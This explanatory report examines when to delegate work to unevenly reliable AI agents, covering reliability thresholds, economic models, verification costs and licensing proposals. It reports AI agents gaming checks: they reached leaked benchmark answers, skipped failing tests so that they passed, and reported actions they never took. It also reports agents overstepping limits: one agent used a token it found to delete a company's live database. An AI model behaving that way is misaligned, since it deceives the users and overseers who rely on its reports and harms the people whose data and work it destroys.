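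A strict test will also reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 3,000 trials on average is three times better than the minimum, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to be nearly sixty times better than the minimum. A longer test that allowed a few failures would be fairer, though more expensive.

Aviation can't prove its target through trials either, since that would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Engineers rely heavily on analysing how each part can fail, and regulators require critical flight software to behave the same way every time. Agents don't behave that consistently, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of operating conditions. For now, anyone trying to show that an agent meets a very high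 minimum has to rely mostly on trials.

The trials themselves need to be nearly free of errors. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA set-up, they found three ways for an agent to reach the answers. Some answers were in a folder that the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was a test. Copies of the answers were also online, and agents often went straight to them. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common websites that host the benchmark. They also found that agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Mistakes like these can shift a score by several points, far more than the difference between 99% and 99.9%. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time.

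### Many people would fail too

One objection is that human workers don't meet such standards. People typically score just over 90% on GAIA. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that unpredictable failures stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. Even a licensing exam that sets a minimum for every part doesn't require 99.9%. Rejecting an agent for missing a standard that its human predecessor also missed could leave customers worse off.

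Rabanser and colleagues answer by distinguishing work that a person reviews from work that runs unattended. A bad suggestion from a coding agent is mostly an annoyance if a programmer reads the code before using it, but when an agent issues refunds unattended, its mistakes reach customers. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. This distinction allows imperfect agents to do a lot of work, as long as reviewing it doesn't take more effort than the agents save.

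The distinction resolves only part of the objection, because many people also work without review. If a clerk answers routine questions alone and gets 95% right, an agent that gets 97% right is an improvement, even though it would fail a 99% minimum. By the break-even rule, a 99.9% minimum makes sense when a mistake loses 999 times what a correct answer gains. That ratio may apply to a chemical plant's controls but is very unlikely to apply to questions about opening hours.

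The minimum should therefore depend on the task, as it does in the industrial standards. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, recommends that organisations set minimums for all four dimensions before an agent leaves testing, with higher ones for consistency and safety in a chatbot that handles money than in an internal research assistant. It doesn't propose numbers for either system.

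The submission suggests the same three to five nines for critical infrastructure, and said in March 2026 that no agent came close. Agents have improved since, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that if the linear trend in agents' reliability scores continued, they would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers don't believe it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

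## The case for delegating only where failure can be foreseen

An agent that can't meet a minimum standard on every task may still be worth using if someone can withhold the tasks it would get wrong. On this view, uneven reliability does harm only when the user can't foresee where the agent will fail. The bookkeeper can process foreign invoices herself if she knows that her agent fails on them. Otherwise, she may not discover the mistakes until a supplier complains.

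Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, states the argument most precisely. He treats the decision to use an agent as an information problem that depends on whether the user can tell in advance which tasks the agent will do well and which it will do badly.

### An uneven bridge

Gans begins with a bridge on which stiff spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres that sag. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the walker will accept an average of up to 6 metres, she should refuse the bridge, even though the simple average of 5 metres is within her limit.

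An agent knows how to do some tasks but is weak at the tasks that fall between them. These weak areas are wide, so a user whose tasks are spread across the whole range will run into them more often than their number suggests.

A user who can foresee where an agent will fail can delegate the tasks it does reliably and do the rest herself. She may even prefer an agent whose reliability is uneven. Suppose two agents are equally reliable on average, but one falls short of the reliability she needs on every task, while the other meets it on some tasks. Only the second agent is useful to her, because she can give it the tasks it does reliably.

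### Error in the gaps

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and each task has a numerical correct answer. The answers follow Brownian motion, the standard model of a random path, so the difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between their tasks. The agent knows the answers at random points along the line, averaging λ per unit of length. For a task between two known points, its guess lies on the straight line connecting the two known answers.

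In a gap of length X, a task at distance d from the left end has an expected squared error of d(X − d)/X. The error is zero at both ends and largest, at X/4, in the middle. The average error that a user meets follows in three steps:

1. Averaged over all positions in the gap, the error is X/6.
2. The average gap has length 1/λ. But a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and the gap it falls in has an average length of 2/λ.
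3. The average error over the user's tasks is therefore (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest.

Gans sets the payoff from a perfect answer at 1 and the payoff from not using the agent at 0. An answer with some error has a payoff of 1 − error/q, where q is the largest error at which the agent is still worth using. Higher stakes mean a smaller q. The average error is 1/(3λ), so a user who knows only that average expects a payoff of 1 − 1/(3λq) per task. Gans writes R for 3λq, the largest tolerable error divided by the average error, which makes the expected payoff 1 − 1/R. Using the agent is worthwhile only if R is at least 1.

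Suppose R is 0.8. A user who can't foresee the agent's errors loses 0.25 per task if she delegates everything, so she does better to decline and get 0. With the same agent, a user who can see the expected error on each task beforehand delegates only when it is below q, which happens about 52% of the time. By Gans's formula, she gains 0.278 per task, averaged over all her tasks, including those she doesn't delegate. Delegating the remaining tasks too would lose 0.528 on the same basis, leaving her with the first user's net loss of 0.25.

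Gans calls the second user "calibrated", but what she needs is discrimination, because a well-calibrated agent can still leave her without a map.

### A better agent or a better map

Doubling the density of known points doubles R. Gans's formulas give these payoffs per task:

| R | Delegating everything | Seeing the error and choosing | Share of tasks she chooses to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.50 | 0.14 | 29% |
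| 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.28 | 52% |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 80% |
| 3.2 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 97% |

When R rises from 0.4 to 0.8, a user without a map gains nothing, because she should decline the agent both times. A user with a map gains 0.13. Scale and calibration are therefore complements below the threshold, where a better agent helps only if the user has a map. Above it they are substitutes, because the map adds less as R rises. Having a map adds about 0.10 at R = 1.6 and less than 0.01 at R = 3.2. The map adds most when R is close to 1, which is also where people are most likely to disagree about whether to adopt an agent.

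Many models have a slower reasoning mode that costs more but makes fewer mistakes, and a map can also show when to use it. Suppose reasoning costs 0.2 per task and works like a second, independent estimate with an error of q. Under Gans's rule, a user who can see the error of the fast answer should accept that answer when the error is below 0.56q, use reasoning when it is between 0.56q and 4q, and not delegate the task when it is higher.

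Scaling reduces error everywhere but doesn't change its relative unevenness. With twice as many pylons, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres. The walker still spends 80% of her time on the long spans, so the average span she experiences is still 1.36 times the plain average the engineer calculates. When known points fall at random, that ratio is 2 at any density. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

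This result is easy to overstate. For a user whose tolerance stays the same, quadrupling the density from R = 0.8 cuts the share of tasks she should withhold from the agent from 48% to 3%. Surprises stay common only if people give better agents riskier work, which lowers q as λ rises. That seems likely, but the model doesn't include this behavior.

To make an agent more even, its developer has to add knowledge in the widest gaps. A new point in the middle of a gap lowers the total error in proportion to the square of the gap's length, so filling an 8-metre gap helps sixteen times as much as filling a 2-metre one. On a benchmark with one question per gap, both would raise the score equally. If the known points were random, such a benchmark would also make the agent look twice as good as its users find it, and a company relying on it could adopt an agent that makes more work for its staff than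 it saves. Some real benchmarks, however, are deliberately built from rare and difficult tasks, which could make an agent look worse than it is in daily use.

### Why the map is slow to learn

Users seldom know in advance where an agent is reliable, so they must find out by delegating tasks and checking the results. Gans models a user who believes that the agent's error is similar on similar tasks, so she learns something about nearby tasks from each check. If she always tests the task she is least sure about, her greatest remaining uncertainty eventually falls at least in proportion to γ/t, where t is the number of tests and γ is the most she could learn from t tests about the agent's error across all tasks.

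When tasks vary in many independent ways, γ grows nearly as fast as t, so the bound hardly falls. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2), halving the bound takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks vary in one way, and about 20 times as many if they vary in ten. Reliability is therefore much easier to map for a narrow workflow with fixed templates than for open-ended research.

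The theorem puts an upper bound on uncertainty, guaranteeing that a methodical tester learns at least this fast. It doesn't show that nobody could learn faster, although Gans calls it a "speed limit on mastery". The better reason to expect slow learning is that hardly anyone tests methodically. In high-stakes work, people delegate only what they already believe is safe, so they learn nothing about the rest.

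This leads to what Gans calls the abstention trap. When the developer improves the agent on tasks that a cautious user avoids, the improvement is worth nothing to the user until she tries one of those tasks, which she may never do. She does notice improvements near the edge of what she already delegates, because good results there make her more willing to try neighbouring tasks.

An update can also make an agent worse, which is arguably a more serious problem than the trap. Gans assumes this never happens, so an old map of the agent's reliability can only be too cautious. But one software release caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. After an update, a user therefore needs to retest the tasks she delegates as well as those she keeps. She can do some of this safely on old work, for example by running last year's foreign invoices through the agent and comparing the results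 with her own.

### How far to trust the model

Real tasks don't lie on a line, but Gans shows that the inspection paradox also holds in higher dimensions, where a random task is more likely to fall in one of the larger empty regions. The exact results, including 1/(3λ), hold only in one dimension.

A more important assumption is that known points are equally dense on average everywhere. Training data is plentiful for some kinds of work and scarce for others, such as specialised technical writing or tasks in minority languages. Gans acknowledges that uneven density would leave some regions hard even for a very large model. Relative unevenness stays constant in his analysis because of how he scatters the points, so real agents may become more or less even as they grow.

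Gans's least realistic assumption is that the agent makes the best possible guess from what it knows. Its error then depends only on a task's distance from the known points and is tiny close to them. The school problem about kiwis doesn't fit, because the irrelevant remark that threw the models off hardly moves the problem at all in a person's eyes. The remark may have moved it a long way on the model's own line, but the user can't see that line. A map based on what people consider similar will therefore be wrong exactly where agents surprise them. Gans's agent also gives one answer per task, whereas a real one may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

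The central claim holds without these assumptions. However error is distributed, a user who can see where it falls and decline the bad tasks does at least as well as one who has to take every task. The size of the advantage does depend on the assumptions, and on the user having an exact map of the errors without effort or expense. With a noisy map, the result falls somewhere between those of the two users.

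### Publishing a profile

Developers could help users foresee where a model will fail. Morris and colleagues suggest that the system card released with a model include its jaggedness profile, which shows how it scores on different tasks compared with people. A model could also decline a task it does badly and recommend another model. Software that assigns work to agents could read their profiles automatically.

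The main difficulty is choosing what to list. Morris and colleagues consider three kinds of profile:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Ten or twenty categories would fit in a short document, but a user may not know which abilities her task needs.
- Practical skills, such as coding or writing. These are easier to relate to a job, but one American list has 232 work activities and a European one has about 14,000 skills.
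- The tasks people actually use AI for. This would interest policymakers most, but it changes constantly and always lags behind.

A short profile hides the gaps inside each category. In 2024, nobody could have told from a high mathematics score that a model might answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. A long profile requires a lot of testing. Showing 99% success takes about 300 flawless trials per skill, so the European list would need around 4.2 million trials, and someone would have to repeat at least some of them for each new model.

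Users also can't tell from scores relative to people whether to delegate. In Morris and colleagues' example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 75% of the visual puzzles, against a human average of 64%. But if a mistake loses nine times what a success gains, an agent that fails a quarter of the time isn't worth using, however it compares with people. A profile meant for delegation should therefore give success rates as well as relative scores.

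Morris and colleagues leave measuring real models to later work. They accept that profiles might confuse users, and that a bare model's profile may differ from that of a finished product with a search engine and a calculator.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A profile covers the tasks on a list, but users also need to know about untested tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether an AI will succeed from what a question demands. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about what Sally believes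 after Anne has moved her things might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those that five people settled on (average correlation 0.86). The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor that takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly.

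The predictor's discrimination averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of it. Using only a model's average accuracy would give 0.5, the same as guessing. A language model that the researchers trained to predict success from the question's text did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings evidently capture information that also applies to new material. The predictor's probabilities were also accurate on average, with a calibration error of only 0.04 in the hardest test.

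What these figures are worth to a user depends on her stakes. Take an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, in work where a mistake loses nine times what a success gains. Delegating everything loses 1 per task on average. With a forecast, she can delegate only the tasks with at least a 90% chance of success. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, and the scores behind them follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, she gets these results:

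| Questions | Discrimination | Share delegated | Success rate on those | Average gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 46% | 96% | 0.26 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 41% | 95% | 0.21 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 30% | 94% | 0.12 |

A forecast as good as ADeLe's turns a heavy loss into a modest gain, between a seventh and a third of the 0.80 that a perfect forecast would gain.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports that predictions of how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks are about 88% accurate. That figure matches the preprint's discrimination score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but a discrimination score isn't the share of predictions that are correct. The score for GPT-4o on new benchmarks was 0.83.

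The results were worse for reasoning models, the kind that now power most agents. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, discrimination dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so predicting the failures of a late-2026 model would require much harder questions.

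The method has also had little testing on agents. Nearly all the questions ask for a single written answer, while an agent may take hundreds of actions, any of which can fail for reasons that the original request doesn't reveal. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. An office could make similar estimates from its own records by rating past tasks and noting which ones the agent got wrong. These should be more reliable than forecasts based on public benchmarks, since the new tasks would resemble the old ones.

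### Granting authority one step at a time

Organisations have to set limits for their agents before they have good information about where those agents fail. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, argues that they should grant authority separately for each step of a workflow. Neighbouring steps often use the same screen and vocabulary, so an agent's success at one makes it look ready for the next. Companies then extend its authority almost without deciding to, for instance by adding a button that sends the agent's draft with one click.

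His remedy is a "delegation contract", an internal record of what the agent may do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, and who is accountable. The contract has three levels of independence. At the first, the agent only drafts or recommends. At the second, it acts alone when a case passes set checks. At the third, it completes a defined class of routine cases without prior approval, while people monitor the results and can withdraw its authority.

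Holmström's example is customer support for billing. The agent starts by drafting replies that a person sends. If it does well, it may answer simple questions about an invoice's status by itself, but only when the payment records match and it can cite the invoice and the approved policy. It must pass the case to a person if the records contradict each other, or if the customer mentions hardship or fraud. It may never waive a fee. A change of model, billing policy or software triggers a new review, because the change may have made the map out of date.

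Holmström considers such a contract unnecessary for casual uses such as brainstorming, but necessary wherever an agent's output regularly becomes an organisation's action. He thinks it isn't enough for safety-critical or irreversible decisions. The proposal is conceptual, and he offers no data on whether companies with these contracts have fewer failures.

The contract's advantage is that a company can write one without knowing exactly where the agent fails. It limits the damage by withholding the most harmful actions, and it relies on triggers that staff can recognise in a case, such as a missing record, rather than on a forecast of the agent's errors. But those triggers reflect what people find difficult. An uneven agent may handle a hardship claim well and then misread an ordinary invoice that sets off none of them. Holmström includes low confidence among the triggers, but agents' confidence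 often doesn't distinguish their correct answers from their errors well enough for that to help much.

He also wants managers to track reopened tickets and how often cases that began as routine turn out to involve exceptions. From these records, managers would gradually learn where the triggers miss failures, but only after some customers had received wrong answers.

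## The case for delegating where mistakes are cheap to catch

A user who can't predict where an agent will fail may still be able to spot its mistakes when the work comes back. On this view, even a very uneven agent is acceptable when its results are easy to check and bad ones are easy to undo. If a programmer can test new code in a few seconds and delete it when it fails, a strange mistake takes her no more time to deal with than an ordinary one.

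### The break-even success rate

Suppose a task takes the user H minutes by hand, while instructing the agent and checking its result take c minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the user redoes the task whenever it fails, delegating takes c + (1 − p)H minutes on average. Delegating saves time when p is above c/H. For a one-hour task with 15 minutes of instructing and checking, the agent needs to succeed more than 25% of the time. If instructing and checking take 50 minutes, it needs to succeed more than about 83% of the time.

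For a single attempt, only the average success rate matters. Suppose a user delegates tasks that would each take her an hour. An even agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at any of them, while an uneven one always succeeds at 60% of them and always fails at the rest. If she spends 15 minutes instructing and checking the agent on each task, and does the failed tasks herself, either agent takes up 39 minutes of her time per task on average. Knowing in advance which tasks the uneven agent fails, and doing those herself from the start, would reduce the average to 33 minutes, a saving of only six. The agents differ more if she tries again after a failure, because retrying helps only with the even one.

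Researchers at OpenAI applied the same reasoning to office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experienced professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with that of other professionals. On the 220 tasks they graded, doing the task took a professional 404 minutes on average and assessing a model's version took 109, so the break-even success rate is about 27%. The paper calculates how fast professionals would be if they reviewed each output and redid the task when it wasn't good enough. Speeds are relative to working without AI:

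| Model | Outputs preferred to the professional's | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its outputs 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who tried it once per task would have been only 12% faster. The success rates are strict because an output that was usable but slightly worse than the professional's counted as a failure. But the figures for repeated attempts assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which isn't true of an agent that always fails certain tasks. The calculation also leaves out the harm from mistakes that reviewers miss. Other experts judged about 3% of the GPT-5 outputs that lost to the professional's to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong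 diagnoses and insults to customers.

Newer models would succeed more often than these, but as long as review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model couldn't make these professionals more than 3.7 times as fast.

### Why some work costs more to check

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that a ceiling of this kind will limit the whole economy. Cheaper computing lets agents do more and more work, but people's time for checking it hardly grows. In their model, verifying a task costs

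w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to reveal itself. Experts can often anticipate a result without waiting for it, but they also charge more. An expert who checks twice as fast as a novice for three times the pay makes checking 50% more expensive.

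Catalini and colleagues sort work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They would use agents in the Safe Industrial Zone, and they expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow as agents improve. Checking may also get harder. People learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, so a company that gives all its junior work to agents may run out of people able to review what the agents produce.

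The argument is theoretical, and part of it depends on a definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check that a computer takes over, for example by running a test, as execution rather than human verification, so human verification stays scarce in their model however many checks computers take over. A company deciding what to delegate can still cut its costs a great deal by writing better tests.

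In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy argues that AI does best at tasks where a computer can score each attempt, because a model can then practise them repeatedly. According to O'Reilly, he thinks this explains the jagged frontier. If he is right, agents will often be most reliable on the work that is easiest to check, which makes their unevenness less harmful. But he is talking about scoring during training, and a user may not have the developer's tests.

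### Mistakes that get past the check

The break-even rule assumes that the user catches every mistake. Suppose instead that she catches a share d of them, and that each one she misses costs her the equivalent of L minutes. Delegating then pays when

c + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L] < H

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, instructing it and checking its work takes 15 minutes, and the check catches 70% of mistakes. If each missed mistake loses the user 600 minutes, delegating takes about 37 minutes per task on average, well below the 60 it takes to do the work by hand. If each missed mistake loses her 3,000 minutes, delegating takes about 109 minutes on average, and she should do the work herself. For delegation to be worthwhile in that case, she would have to catch about 87% of the mistakes or find an agent that succeeds more than 95% of the time. The formula assumes that work done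 by hand is always right, so it slightly understates the benefit of delegating for people who are bad at the task. It also ignores the time a reviewer wastes on false alarms.

A company that doesn't bear the whole loss will delegate too much. If 2,500 of the 3,000 minutes fall on its customers, it counts only 34 minutes per task, although the total is still 109. Catalini and colleagues expect this to make unverified agents profitable for individual companies and harmful overall. They want liability rules that make companies pay for the damage.

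### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Several recent experiments measured detection rates by planting errors in scientific papers and having AI systems look for them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. With those detection rates, the agent in the example above would cost this many minutes per task:

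| Share of mistakes caught | A missed mistake costs 600 | A missed mistake costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 227 |
| 71% | 37 | 106 |
| 93% | 25 | 42 |

At the higher stakes, delegation is worthwhile only with the pooled reviewers, and only if running them all adds little to the cost. Pooling reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers also reviewed 316 problems that the checker had reported in published papers and confirmed 83% of them.

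AI reviewers are also unevenly reliable. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers in astrophysics and machine learning, the strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. Two reviewers built specifically for machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in that field.

These experiments tested AI reviewers on papers by human authors, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a person catches an agent's mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) is somewhat closer because its AI reviewer checked AI drafts, each with at most one wrong figure, such as a number from another company's accounts. The reviewer caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

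Each lookup cost 3 minutes and each error that escaped cost 10 hours. Nine lookups therefore beat no checking when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. But a reviewer can also check part of a draft. Leaving aside the time for repairs, the measured detection rates imply these average costs in minutes:

| Drafts with an error | No lookups | One | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
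| 2% | 12 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| 5% | 30 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| 10% | 60 | 44 | 40 | 27 |

A more reliable agent can deliver more undetected mistakes than a less reliable one, even to a user who checks sensibly. When 10% of drafts contain an error, the most efficient policy is to check everything, which catches every error. The most efficient policy drops to a single lookup when only 2% of drafts contain an error, and about 1.4% of drafts then go out with one. The detection rates come from only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, but the same effect will occur wherever a thorough check takes much more effort than a quick one.

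### Twenty edits without a check

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens to documents when nobody checks an AI's edits. The Microsoft researchers used pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The researchers wrote a scoring program for each of 52 fields, from Python code to recipes and music notation, so that changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms wouldn't count as an error but changing it to 800 grams would.

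The 19 models lost half the content on average. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest at the time, lost about a quarter. Python was the main exception, and 17 models preserved it essentially intact. Gemini, which did best overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Early scores were poor predictors of later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. About 80% of the damage came from round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Gemini had a drop that large in 6.5% of its first round trips, and by the end, 38% of its runs had had at least one.

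This pattern is fairly good news for someone who checks every edit, because a large loss is easier to notice than a slow decline, and she can then go back to the previous version. She would need to compare the two versions, though, because a person who reads only the new one may not notice that something is missing. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Software can highlight the differences after a small correction, but it helps less when an edit rearranges the whole document, and edits that split, merge or reclassify material were among the hardest for the model the researchers analysed.

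*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's later clarification of the research, describes the benchmark as a stress test of long work with little human checking, not a measure of whether users get what they wanted. According to the notes, the loss was 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python, and commercial products can reduce it with repeated checks and specialised tools. The researchers' own simple agent, which could edit files and run code, did slightly worse than the same models without tools. Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o kept 15% of the content and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 72%, so the models of late 2026 probably lose less.

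### Work done in ways the user wouldn't allow

A check of the finished result may not show how the agent produced it. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They excluded cases where an agent simply wasn't able to do the task, and looked for agents that had handled a task in ways the user didn't expect. With the help of an AI classifier, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories, including these:

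| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it hadn't taken | 10.3% |
| Acted on things outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Met the target but missed the purpose | 1.9% |

In one case, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent set them to be skipped. Someone who checked only for failed tests would have accepted the work. The study also cites Pochampally and colleagues, who found that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the final output a success.

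Reddit posts are good for identifying kinds of failure but poor for estimating how common they are, because people post about whatever annoys or surprises them. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read descriptions of five kinds of failure. How often participants had experienced a kind of failure had almost no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit.

Participants expected the kinds of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated both acting without permission and bypassing security controls as serious and hard to notice. Some of the correlation may come from inexperience, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as milder and easier to notice.

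If serious mistakes are harder to notice, the average detection rate overstates how much checking helps. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes waste 100 minutes each when missed and the other half waste 1,100, an average of 600. A user who catches 90% of the small ones and 50% of the large ones catches 70% overall, but delegating takes her an average of 47 minutes per task, compared with 37 if she caught 70% of each kind. After an agent exceeded its task, one participant reviewed every change before accepting it rather than trusting the agent's summary. This catches more mistakes but takes longer, so the agent needs a higher success rate.

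### Actions that nobody can undo

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to manage bookings. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a separate test environment, according to the AI Incident Database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent ran into an obstacle and tried on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

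Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gives the most detailed account, though it has an interest in how the incident is described. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole Railway account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same command directly, the volume was deleted immediately. Information Age reports that Crane said the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, and it now allows 48 hours to undo any deletion.

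No review of the finished work could have prevented this. Catching a mistake is useful only if there is still time to stop or undo it. In the earlier example with a loss of 600 minutes, delegating takes 37 minutes per task when the user can reverse the mistakes she finds. If she can't reverse any of them, delegating with the same agent and review takes at least 75 minutes, and she is better off doing the work herself.

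One remedy is to require approval before any irreversible step. Users don't seem to mind being asked. In the survey for *Babysitting AI Agents*, participants rated the severity of unnecessary permission requests at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing security controls. But approval works only if the agent requests it, and the PocketOS agent didn't. Railway also offers tokens that work in only one environment, and such a token would have prevented the agent from deleting the live database.

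## The case for licensing agents as professionals are licensed

A programmer can test an agent's code, but a patient who asks an agent to renew a prescription has no good way to check the answer. Few patients can judge a human doctor's skill either, so a public board examines doctors, limits what they may do and can take away their licences. Supporters of licensing want an outside body to do the same for AI agents, which would restrict an unevenly reliable agent to the tasks it has been shown to do well.

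The idea of licensing AI agents as professionals has gone furthest in American medicine. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the current rules no longer fit medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lung lesions. A general-purpose model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions, and several companies may have helped build it.

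### Exams, supervised practice and a limited scope

Bressman, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues model their licence for AI systems on a doctor's career. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, an AI system would first take tests on a defined set of skills and then work under supervision at approved hospitals, much as a resident does. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital could allow fewer functions than the licence, and could switch the system off if its results fell short. The developer would run updated tests every year. A board could order repairs, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence.

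For an uneven agent, the most important part of a licence is the list of functions it permits. An agent that reads scans well but doses drugs badly could be licensed only to read scans, and its average performance across medicine would be irrelevant. But someone first has to find out which functions the agent performs reliably enough to license.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar licence in *JAMA* in April 2026, with a more exact entry test. Bergman told Penn LDI that an agent would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. This is stricter than the human pass mark, since most candidates who score below the median still become doctors. But an exam score combines answers on many subjects, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. The supervised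 period, in which clinicians review the agent's work on a set number of patients, may reveal such weaknesses.

In Bergman's example, an agent at a rural clinic that has lost its doctors might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. He argues that supervised AI can only help a country's existing doctors do more, so a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians requires agents that do some work with little or no supervision. On this argument, a licence that required supervision permanently would give up most of the benefit.

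*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, is much more favourable to developers. The state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days, and companies could start on a two-year provisional licence. The bill includes licences for full autonomy, even in critical and time-sensitive cases.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
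|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Ideally a new federal board | A new federal office | A state licensing division |
| Holder of the licence | The AI system | A model in a particular setting | The company |
| Standard | Tests of defined skills | At least the human median on medical exams | Human safety benchmarks |
| Supervised stage | Pilot in approved centres | Set number of patients | Two-year provisional licence |
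| Renewal | Tests rerun every year | Every one or two years | Under rules the state would write |

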